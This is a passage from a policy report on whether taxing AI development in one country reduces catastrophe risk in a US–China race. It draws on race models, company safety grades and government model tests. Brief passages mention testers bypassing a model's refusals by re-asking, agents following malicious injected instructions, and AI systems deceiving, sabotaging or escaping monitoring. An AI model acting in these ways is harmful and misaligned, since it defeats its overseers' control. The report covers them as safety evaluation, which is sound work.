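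The political stake also makes it matter again who wins, even when the countries share the risk of disaster. When the two countries improve to 8% and 28%, the risk of disaster falls by about three percentage points, but the rival's chance of winning safely rises from about 32% to 40%. The tax is worth it only if enmity is below about 0.39.

In these figures, a safe victory by the taxing country counts as harmless. Amodei does not think it would be. In the same essay, he called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk". If a government thought a safe victory by its own companies would be 20% as bad as a disaster, the political downside of the tax under winner-only risk would fall from 3.5 points to 1.7.

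### When the race itself is the danger

So far we have taken the two countries' risks as given, with the tax changing them slightly. Critics of racing argue that the race itself creates most of the risk, and that the winner may not control the AI it builds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for the United States: it may lose the race, the competition may start a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. Even a state that could use superintelligence to dominate all the others might itself be dominated by an AI beyond human control.

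Winning the race is worth less to a country when the winner is likely to lose control of its AI. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 10% if the taxing country wins and 30% if its rival does. Shifting ten points of win probability to the rival then harms the taxing country as much as a 5.5-point rise in disaster risk. If racing has instead pushed both risks to 80%, the same shift is only as harmful as a one-point rise, because most victories end in disaster whoever wins. A tax that lowered both risks from 80% to 78% would more than make up for that harm.

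These formulas leave out war. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make the balance of power harder to judge. A slower race might ease those pressures. But they note that analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war, and a tax that lets a rival overtake the leader would produce such a shift.

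Others doubt that either country can win the race decisively. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Abiri adds that leads do not last, citing a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. According to a report quoted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, acting alone may be sensible if the United States can gain and keep a decisive advantage, but if AI spreads too easily for that, no single actor can dictate terms. In that case, the winner's care would not be enough to determine the outcome, and it is better to assume that the countries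 share the risk.

These replies are stronger arguments against speeding up than for taxing alone, because a one-sided tax does not end the race unless the rival also slows down. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to improve safety alone and with others and to avoid provoking a race. Their judgement about China matters most here, because a tax could make the United States look less threatening but could not by itself stop a rival that was already racing.

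## Is the untaxed rival less careful in fact?

The untaxed rival is probably less careful if it is China, whose leading AI developers publish less about safety and get lower safety ratings than the best American companies. If the rival is the United States, the evidence mostly suggests it is more careful. But very little of this evidence concerns the disaster in the race models, in which a developer loses control of an advanced system.

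Nobody has measured how likely a disaster would be if either country won. Researchers have instead compared laws, companies' safety plans and the behaviour of finished models, and these comparisons don't all agree.

### What each government requires

The US federal government relies mostly on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers may share advanced models with the government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the resulting process as contested and incomplete, with no single agency in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting models.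 The Commerce Department had also agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

Some American measures are binding. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, although the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The department used an export-control directive and cited national security, so the order shows that the federal government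 can stop a model but little about how it would judge the risk of losing control of one.

China has binding rules on generative AI, but its regulators concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. They pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of human control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Communist Party's political goals shape what "AI safety" means in China. Strict enforcement of content rules is therefore poor evidence of care about the catastrophic risks that matter in a race model.

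Beijing has mostly issued guidance on severe risks. Its internet regulator has been updating a national AI Safety Governance Framework and has not rushed to add binding laws, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 of the framework warned that criminals could train malicious models from open ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found an unsatisfying countermeasure. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI. Official concern has grown since then, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of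 control and AI-related biological risks.

### What they promised in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the White House is considering making it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

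The accord should make American developers somewhat more careful if the companies keep to it. Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, even forcing every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% would lower the risk of disaster only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would keep racing.

A few days earlier, Trump and President Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Both governments evidently see some danger, but neither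 has accepted a limit on its own developers as a result.

### How the companies compare

The broadest comparison of companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. One of them, Robert Trager, co-wrote several of the race models discussed above. The table leaves out the French company Mistral and counts London-based Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it.

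| Company | Country | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | F | F |
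| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | F |

The five American companies score about 1.8 on average and the three Chinese companies about 0.7, by this report's calculation. But xAI scores below two of the Chinese companies, and those two also score above Meta on current harms. The argument therefore needs to distinguish between companies, not just countries, because Anthropic losing ground to DeepSeek does not have the same implications as xAI losing ground to Alibaba.

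The last column grades each company's strategy for existential risk, its internal monitoring and its safety research, so it is the most relevant to the disaster in the race models. Three American companies lead, but none gets better than a D+, and the reviewers judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". The grades support the claim that Chinese developers do less, but they are no reason to think that an American victory would be safe.

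The grades also partly reflect how much each company discloses. The panel worked from public documents and a survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. None of the three Chinese companies graded has published a safety framework, so any precautions they take in private would earn them little credit. The panel did not grade Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, or ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

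Still, outsiders needn't assume the best of companies that refuse to publish their plans. Several Chinese developers signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 to publish such frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. People Asia Society's delegation met at the 2026 conference said Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority of their own.

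Several of them also blamed American chip restrictions for leaving Chinese labs with less computing power for testing. These restrictions resemble a tax that the United States imposes on its rival's developers. If the complaint is accurate, it fits the low-θ case in Jensen and colleagues' model, in which costlier compute makes systems less safe. But Chinese companies want the restrictions lifted, which is a reason to treat the complaint cautiously.

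The panel's evidence stops at June 3, 2026, and some Chinese practice has changed since then. Concordia AI has reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and restrictions in Kimi on cyberattacks.

### What tests of the models measured

Government testers have found weak protection against misuse in Chinese models. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

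Those step counts measure capability. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see how much the models could do, so the exercise shows that Kimi K3's protections are weak but not how much better the American ones are.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got round this by asking again. Leading Chinese developers also tend to release their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them, including by removing the safeguards. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw these copies. This is the best evidence that the Chinese side takes less care to prevent misuse.

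Sharing findings makes misuse easier, but its effect on the race is less clear. In Gan's model, sharing erodes head starts, so it may also make the race somewhat less intense.

Other tests are less directly related to the disaster. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. This measures security, or how easily an outsider can hijack an agent. The report also assesses ideological alignment, and CAISI is instructed to look for "malign foreign influence" in Chinese models, but a model can repeat a government's propaganda while remaining entirely under its developer's control.

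Concordia AI's monitoring platform comes closest to measuring how careful developers are. It gives models a risk index for loss of control and for cyber, biological and chemical misuse. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that over one year, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every category, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had early spikes in misuse risk that later came down. xAI's Grok, an American model family, had a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

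All of these tests examine existing models. Under winner-only risk, the argument is about the system each country would build if it won, which would be much more capable than anything on the market. Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are far more capable than other models but about as safe. A developer's good safety record with today's models may therefore not last.

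### Does one side's care depend on the other's?

Some American companies have stated in writing that their precautions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger once someone else had created it.

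This reasoning follows from the formula for shared risk, under which a careless rival makes everyone else's precautions less worthwhile. If the rival's system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, cutting the risk from one's own system by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.7 points. If the rival's has an 80% chance, the same cut lowers it by only 0.2 points.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy. It argued that pausing while others went ahead without strong protections could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. This is essentially the argument against a one-sided tax, applied to companies instead of countries.

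According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. AI companies that have recently called for a slowdown all make it conditional on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that each can verify, and no company has offered to go first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have replaced it.

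These statements suggest that American developers take less care when others do, which would make care a strategic complement for them, at least when it is falling. In their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han found the same tendency in individuals. The gap in care between the two countries is therefore not fixed, and American standards may fall towards Chinese ones if Chinese developers release dangerous systems without safeguards.

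A company can cite a competitor's system only if that system is comparable to its own. American companies' lead therefore partly protects their standards, and a US tax that shortened the lead would weaken that protection. The models leave out this drawback of taxing alone because none of them contains such a rule.

According to AI Frontiers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no frameworks that could contain such clauses, although the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a risk mitigation strategy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the three companies for deferring entirely to government guidance. If the companies do work this way, how careful they are depends more on the Chinese government than on what American companies do, and American restraint would change their practices only if it first influenced Chinese officials.

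### How far ahead the United States is

The most thorough estimate of the lead comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times DeepSeek's (this report's calculation).

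DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private. But CAISI is not neutral, since part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI.

Other estimates of the gap are smaller. UK AISI found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's overall estimate of four months.

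Percentages are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Yet Abiri had cited a gap of 2% before that period began. The figures are clearly based on different measures, and a gap of a few per cent on a test that most models nearly pass can correspond to a large difference in ability.

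All the estimates put the United States ahead of China. A US tax is therefore the harder case described earlier, in which the rival tends to speed up.

### Are both countries racing for the same prize?

A race model assumes that both sides want the same thing. There is a serious case that China's leaders instead want to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI devices and agents (more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030) but none for reaching general intelligence. According to Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis in ChinaTechNews, Chinese companies also put more weight on efficiency, while American labs use plentiful chips to maximize performance.

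But cheap models may be the best that companies short of chips can build. Some Chinese developers are clearly aiming for more advanced AI. DeepSeek describes its goal as artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them.

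Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI is not a true race, because only one side can have the prize in a race, whereas anyone can run DeepSeek's models without leaving less for others. They compare AI to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. If one hunter goes for the stag, the other does best to join in. In the game of chicken, by contrast, two drivers speed towards a cliff, and once one has swerved, the other does best to keep going.

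The effect of a one-sided tax depends heavily on which game describes the race, because a rival has reason to match restraint in a stag hunt but to press on in a game of chicken. Babic and Wong's argument is convincing for ordinary commercial AI. It doesn't settle what would happen if the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting military dominance, since only one country could hold that position.

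The lottery contest still applies if China values that prize less. A country that values the prize half as much behaves as though effort cost it twice as much, so China would be even more clearly behind. Its carelessness would then matter less for a final disaster caused by the winner and more for misuse and accidents during the race.

### How much weight the premise can carry

The claim that Chinese developers are less careful than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is fairly well supported for published plans and protection against misuse. For loss of control, it is plausible but weakly supported, and it does not hold for some pairs of companies.

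The size of the difference matters as much as its direction. The earlier example gave the careful country a 10% risk and its rival 30%, but no evidence supports a gap that large. With that gap, a 50% tax on the leader added 1.9 percentage points to the overall risk, and China would have to cut its risk by 4.4 points to cancel the increase. With a gap of five points, the tax would add about half a point, and China would have to cut its risk by 1.1 points.

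If China were the taxing country, the same difference in care would favour the tax. Suppose a Chinese victory carried a 30% risk and an American one 10%, and China's costs before the tax were one and a half times America's. A 50% Chinese tax would lower the overall risk from 18.0% to 16.2%, because the safer country would become more likely to win. Chinese officials would probably reject this argument, and could dispute that America is more careful by pointing to xAI's grades and Washington's reliance on voluntary participation.

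Better data would narrow the range. The most useful data would come from testing both countries' best models, with their normal safeguards on, for deception, sabotage and attempts to escape monitoring. Comparing equally capable models would help to separate how careful a developer is from how far ahead or behind it is in the race. Outsiders would also need to know how much computing power each company devotes to safety and what precautions it takes when it uses a new model internally, before release. If the US–China incident channel leads the two governments to exchange reports of systems that escaped their developers' control, those reports would be the first direct evidence of how often each side's precautions fail.

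## How long can a leading country hold back before it is overtaken?

A country that is six months ahead could probably halt for longer than six months before its rival caught up, because part of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader. In one model of two countries, the halt could last a year. A moderate tax slows the leader much less than a halt does, so the leader is unlikely to lose its lead. Slowing down can still raise the total risk of disaster if the delay comes late in development, when the rival can develop a dangerous system too.

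### Research and copying

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader, here the taxing country, and a follower, here its rival. Both go through the takeoff period from Gan's other model, during which a capability index rises from 0 to 1. At full speed, the leader behaves like one of that model's three labs. It uses half its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, and finishes after 18 months.

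The rival starts six months behind. Each month its capability grows by

own research + δ × (leader's capability − rival's capability)

The second term is diffusion, meaning what the rival learns or copies from the leader. In Gan's baseline, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the rival's progress at the start. If both countries had the same capability at the same date, the rival's own research would advance it at only 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could match that pace with under 2% of its usual research compute.

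Both countries also build up safety knowledge over time, as the three labs did, but Gan assumes that the rival learns half as fast as the leader. A year of learning therefore reduces the danger from the rival's later systems to about 60% of what it would otherwise be (calculated here), compared with 36% for the leader's. At full speed, three quarters of the leader's risk comes in the second half of the capability index, which the leader covers in the last three months.

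### Why a halt can last longer than the lead

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G<sub>0</sub>, and the rival's own research adds a fixed amount a each month. The gap G then shrinks by a + δG a month. It reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG<sub>0</sub>/a

This is the catch-up time. The ratio u compares diffusion with the rival's own research at the moment of the halt. If the rival was keeping pace until then, its lag in months was G<sub>0</sub>/(a + δG<sub>0</sub>). Dividing the catch-up time by that lag gives

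(1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead allows a six-month halt. When diffusion supplies 80% of the rival's progress (u is about 3.9), the ratio is 2, so the same lead allows a 12-month halt.

The extra time arises because the rival has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. In an example worked out here from these formulas, the gap starts at 100 units. The rival's own research closes 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of whatever gap remains. The rival closes 69 units in the first six months and takes another six months to close the last 31.

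The 12-month figure is an input to Gan's model, however, so its results are not evidence for it. It comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan works backwards from those two judgments to the amount of diffusion that would reconcile them, and nobody has measured that amount directly.

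How quickly a rival catches up depends a great deal on how much it relies on diffusion. The table gives Gan's catch-up times for rivals that are all six months behind but differ in that reliance.

| Diffusion's share of the rival's initial progress | Rival's research pace relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
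| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with computing power equal to the leader's | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

A government needs to know more than how many months China is behind. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the more important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

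Estimates of the lead also vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind proprietary models in early December. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months. If diffusion supplied 80% of the rival's progress in each case, a three-month lead would let the leader halt for about six months, and a nine-month lead would let it halt for about 18 months.

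A lead also loses value if a country saves it for later. If both countries paused AI development, the rival's computing power would keep growing, so it could close the same gap faster by secretly restarting. Gan calculates that the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the rival does through its own research. Diffusion lets the rival narrow the gap by copying the leader, but it doesn't affect this threshold. Once the two countries are level, the rival has nothing left to copy and can overtake only through its own research.

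The threshold is very low in Gan's baseline, where the leader has to reach only 13% of its full speed at the same date and capability. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader needs 0.13², or 1.7%, of its usual research compute. It usually devotes half of its total compute to research, so the minimum is about 0.86% of the total. If the leader only has to stay ahead until it completes the takeoff period, 0.85% is enough, and the rival draws level just as the leader finishes in month 47.

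Below that, the leader can lose. If it puts 0.5% of its compute into research and 25% into safety, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months. In Gan's other model, which has three labs and no foreign rival, a research share of 0.06% would maximise the labs' joint payoff. With a foreign rival, that share would let the rival overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

A leader that stays above the threshold can still lose part of its lead. Any pace slower than the rival's current progress narrows the gap, leaving the leader less time to respond to a surprise. At a constant share of 2.5%, the catch-up time falls to a low of 2.9 months. Even in a full-speed race, it falls to 9.9 months.

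### How large a tax would bring the leader to the threshold?

Gan doesn't model a tax, but the results can be applied to one by estimating how much it would cut the compute used for capability research, which depends on how developers respond to the higher price. The table uses two possible responses, both calculated for this report. The first is from the lottery contest, treating effort as research compute, for a leader with half its rival's costs. The second assumes that developers keep spending the same amount on research compute, so doubling the price halves what they buy.

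| Equivalent research share | Leader finishes | Tax needed, lottery contest | Tax needed, constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no tax) | Month 18.0 | None | None |
| 37% | Month 19.8 | 50% | 36% |
| 25% | Month 22.1 | 124% | 100% |
| 5% | Month 33.1 | About 650% | 900% |
| 2.5% | Month 38.4 | About 1,040% | 1,900% |
| 0.85% | Month 46.9 | About 2,000% | About 5,800% |

In Gan's two-country model, a 50% tax would delay the leader by less than two months, and only a tax of thousands of per cent would let the rival overtake. In the lottery contest, a 50% tax always lowers the leader's chance of winning by about ten percentage points. The results differ because Gan's model leaves out luck, so the leader is certain to finish first until the tax reaches the threshold. Real research involves luck, and a smaller lead makes it more likely that an unexpected breakthrough will decide the race.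 The threshold is therefore evidence that a moderate tax wouldn't by itself put the rival ahead, but the tax could still reduce the leader's chance of staying in front.

The calculation assumes that the leader's compute keeps doubling every six months, but a tax might slow that growth too. If the leader's compute doubled every nine months while the rival's still doubled every six, the rival's own research would take almost nine years to match the leader's at the same capability (calculated here), and the leader would finish long before then.

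### What happens to the total risk

Either country can cause a catastrophe while both are still developing, so the leader has more to worry about than keeping its lead. Gan compares several ways for the leader to hold back while the rival continues at full speed. The total in the table is the chance that either country causes a catastrophe before one of them finishes. The next two columns split that total by which country's system causes the first catastrophe, and they may not add up exactly because of rounding.

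| What the leader does | Total risk | From the leader | From the rival | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 months |
| Halts for 12 months and moves research compute into safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 0 |
| Uses 5% for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 months |
| Uses 2.5% for research and 5% for safety | 57% | 24% | 33% | 2.9 months |
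| Uses 0.85% for research and 5% for safety | 72% | 13% | 59% | 0 |
| Moves customer compute into safety, up to 25%, without slowing research | 57% | 41% | 16% | 9.9 months |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 months |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 months |

When safety stays at 5%, the best constant share is 2.5%, counting both risk and a small penalty for delay. Slowing further makes the leader's system safer but gives the rival's system more months in which to cause a disaster, and the total rises from 57% to 72%.

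The halt does best here for reasons that would not apply to a tax. During those 12 months, the leader puts 55% of its compute into safety and learns about twice as fast as usual. By the end, that learning has cut the danger of its later systems to about 11% of what it would otherwise have been. Its compute also quadruples during the halt. When it restarts at full speed, it needs only about 11 more months, so the 12-month halt delays its finish by about five months. These figures are this report's own calculations from Gan's equations.

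Gan (2026) makes the same point about growing compute in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan shows that a leader that starts a year late can repeat its full-speed research path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety or customers. A tax that discouraged developers from buying chips would leave them with fewer chips to restart with, and it would not automatically move any compute into safety.

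A tax is therefore closest to the rows with a constant research share, and a 50% tax would leave the leader only slightly below full speed. Gan finds that at full speed, each extra month of delay lowers cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly danger) by about 0.083. A delay of 1.8 months would cut the risk from the leader's own system from 75% to about 71% (calculated here, leaving out the rival). Moving customer compute into safety lowers the total risk to 57% without slowing the leader, whereas keeping a constant research share reaches 57% only at 2.5% of full speed.

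### Why late delay can backfire

A ceiling on monthly risk produces the worst result in the table. It hardly affects the leader early on, when its systems are not very dangerous, but holds the leader back near the end, when capability is high. Without a rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, but with a rival racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 97%.

While the leader waits near the top of the capability index, the rival can copy from an advanced frontier. Better models also speed up the rival's own research, which is up to ten times as productive at the top of the index as at the bottom. The rival soon catches up in capability but has much less safety knowledge, and the world then has two highly capable and dangerous programmes until one finishes. A rule that makes researchers use older models has a similar effect because it slows research most when new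 models are improving quickly.

A constant cut in research compute is much less prone to this problem. In Gan's equations, nearly all of the extra time comes early, although he describes the delay as spread across the takeoff period. Cutting the research share to 5% adds about 14 months before the halfway point of the capability index and only one month after it (calculated here). The leader therefore spends most of the delay at a level where neither country's system is very dangerous and the rival has less to copy.

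The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It agrees that a constant cut adds most of its time at low capability levels, but considers this a drawback. It wants more time late in development, when haste is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's baseline leaves out this help from AI, since a month of safety work adds the same amount of knowledge at every capability level. If late safety research were much more productive, his ranking could change.

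But the AI Futures Project also accepts that waiting at lower capability may be better if competitors can easily steal or distil the leader's models. Late delay backfires under the same condition in Gan's calculations. The case for slowing down late is therefore much stronger for a country that can keep its rival from copying its models.

A tax at a constant rate would tend to delay development early on. A tax that rose with capability or measured risk would act more like the ceiling. The House bill's token tax, which would rise with unemployment, could have that effect if the most capable systems caused most of the job losses.

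### If the rival's danger continues

All these results assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can stop the other country's system from causing a disaster. Gan calls this a substantive assumption, and also calculates what happens if the rival's system can still cause a catastrophe until the rival finishes too.

| What the leader does | Rival learns about safety half as fast | Rival learns as fast as the leader | Rival learns half as fast and adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
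|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and works on safety | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Uses 7.7% for research and 25% for safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

The 12-month halt, which had brought the risk down to 29%, now leaves it at 94%, because the rival still has to go through the dangerous stage even if the leader makes its own system safe.

Slower development now looks better than a halt. Total risk is 67% if the leader uses 0.85% of its compute for research and 25% for safety, compared with 86% at a 5% research share. A slow leader gives the rival less to copy, so the rival also takes longer to reach the dangerous stage and learns more on the way. Under the earlier assumption, the slower programme was riskier, at 67% compared with 41% for the faster one.

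The rival's caution now matters far more than the leader's exact pace. When the leader uses 7.7% for research, the risk falls from 90% to 51% if the rival learns about safety as fast as the leader. It falls to 35% if the rival also adopts half of the leader's safety progress rather than only learning at its old rate. A country that taxes its developers and expects its rival to remain dangerous therefore has a strong reason to share what it learns about safety, even while it protects the methods that make its models more capable.

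### Slowing the rival as well

A country can also hold back for longer if it slows its rival. In Gan's scenarios, chip restrictions reduce the rival's own research, and better security reduces diffusion.

| Change to the rival | Catch-up time | Total risk if the leader halts as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth in research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
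| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion adds the most time, but the cuts differ in size and Gan doesn't estimate what they would cost. Small cuts to diffusion or to the rival's own research add about the same amount of time. When the catch-up time is twice the lead, as it is here, a 10% cut to either adds about 0.6 months.

Less diffusion can mean a longer or shorter catch-up time, depending on why it is low. If American companies make their models harder to copy, the rival slows down and the leader can wait longer. But if the rival has been copying less than expected and is still only six months behind, its own research must be stronger than expected, and the leader has less time than it thought.

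*美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) reports that American companies are already trying to limit copying. It also reports that the American lead widened again in the second half of 2026, although the ranking it uses had also switched to harder tests. The tilmanr and Schaeffer post prioritizes reducing distillation because distillation may contribute a lot to Chinese models and looks relatively easy to reduce.

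Holding back can slow the rival even without new security measures. The AI Futures Project notes that if American companies have weaker models, Chinese companies have less to distil or steal. It also argues that racing with poor security could let China obtain superhuman capabilities right after American companies do, while going slower and improving security first might leave the United States with a larger lead. Neither argument depends on goodwill from China, but the second depends on companies using the extra time to improve their security, which a tax alone would not make them do.

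### A rival that cannot respond

In Gan's development model, the rival follows a fixed rule. It slows when there is less to copy, but it can't choose to hold back, spend more on research or take more care. His separate model of an agreement to pause lets governments choose, but the risks in the tables above don't reflect such choices.

The fixed rule may at first be a reasonable approximation for a rival that is behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the laggard races until it draws level, whatever the leader does. In the lottery contest, the laggard speeds up by about 10% after a 50% tax on the leader. Given the diminishing returns in Gan's model, that would speed up the rival's own research by about 5% and shorten the catch-up time by only about 0.3 months (calculated here). A government-led crash programme could shorten it much more, and Gan's figures do not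 allow for that.

As in Gan's other model, the inputs are judgments for a scenario. The AI Futures Project, which supplied the main ones, stresses its uncertainty about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. When Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months, the longest possible halt barely changes, at 11.9 months, but only because he adjusts the rival to keep its 12-month catch-up time. Halting also reduces risk less in the slower takeoff. A halt at the best moment lowers the total risk from 87% to 49%, compared with 80% to 29% in the faster takeoff.

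## Must the rival see the restraint and believe it?

A rival can ease off in response to a handicap only if it knows about the handicap and expects it to last. A tax is easier to observe than a company's promise to slow down, because tax law is public. The rival can see the tax rate, but it has to guess how much the tax has slowed developers, whether the government is offsetting the tax in other ways, and how long the tax will last.

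### What the rival's belief changes

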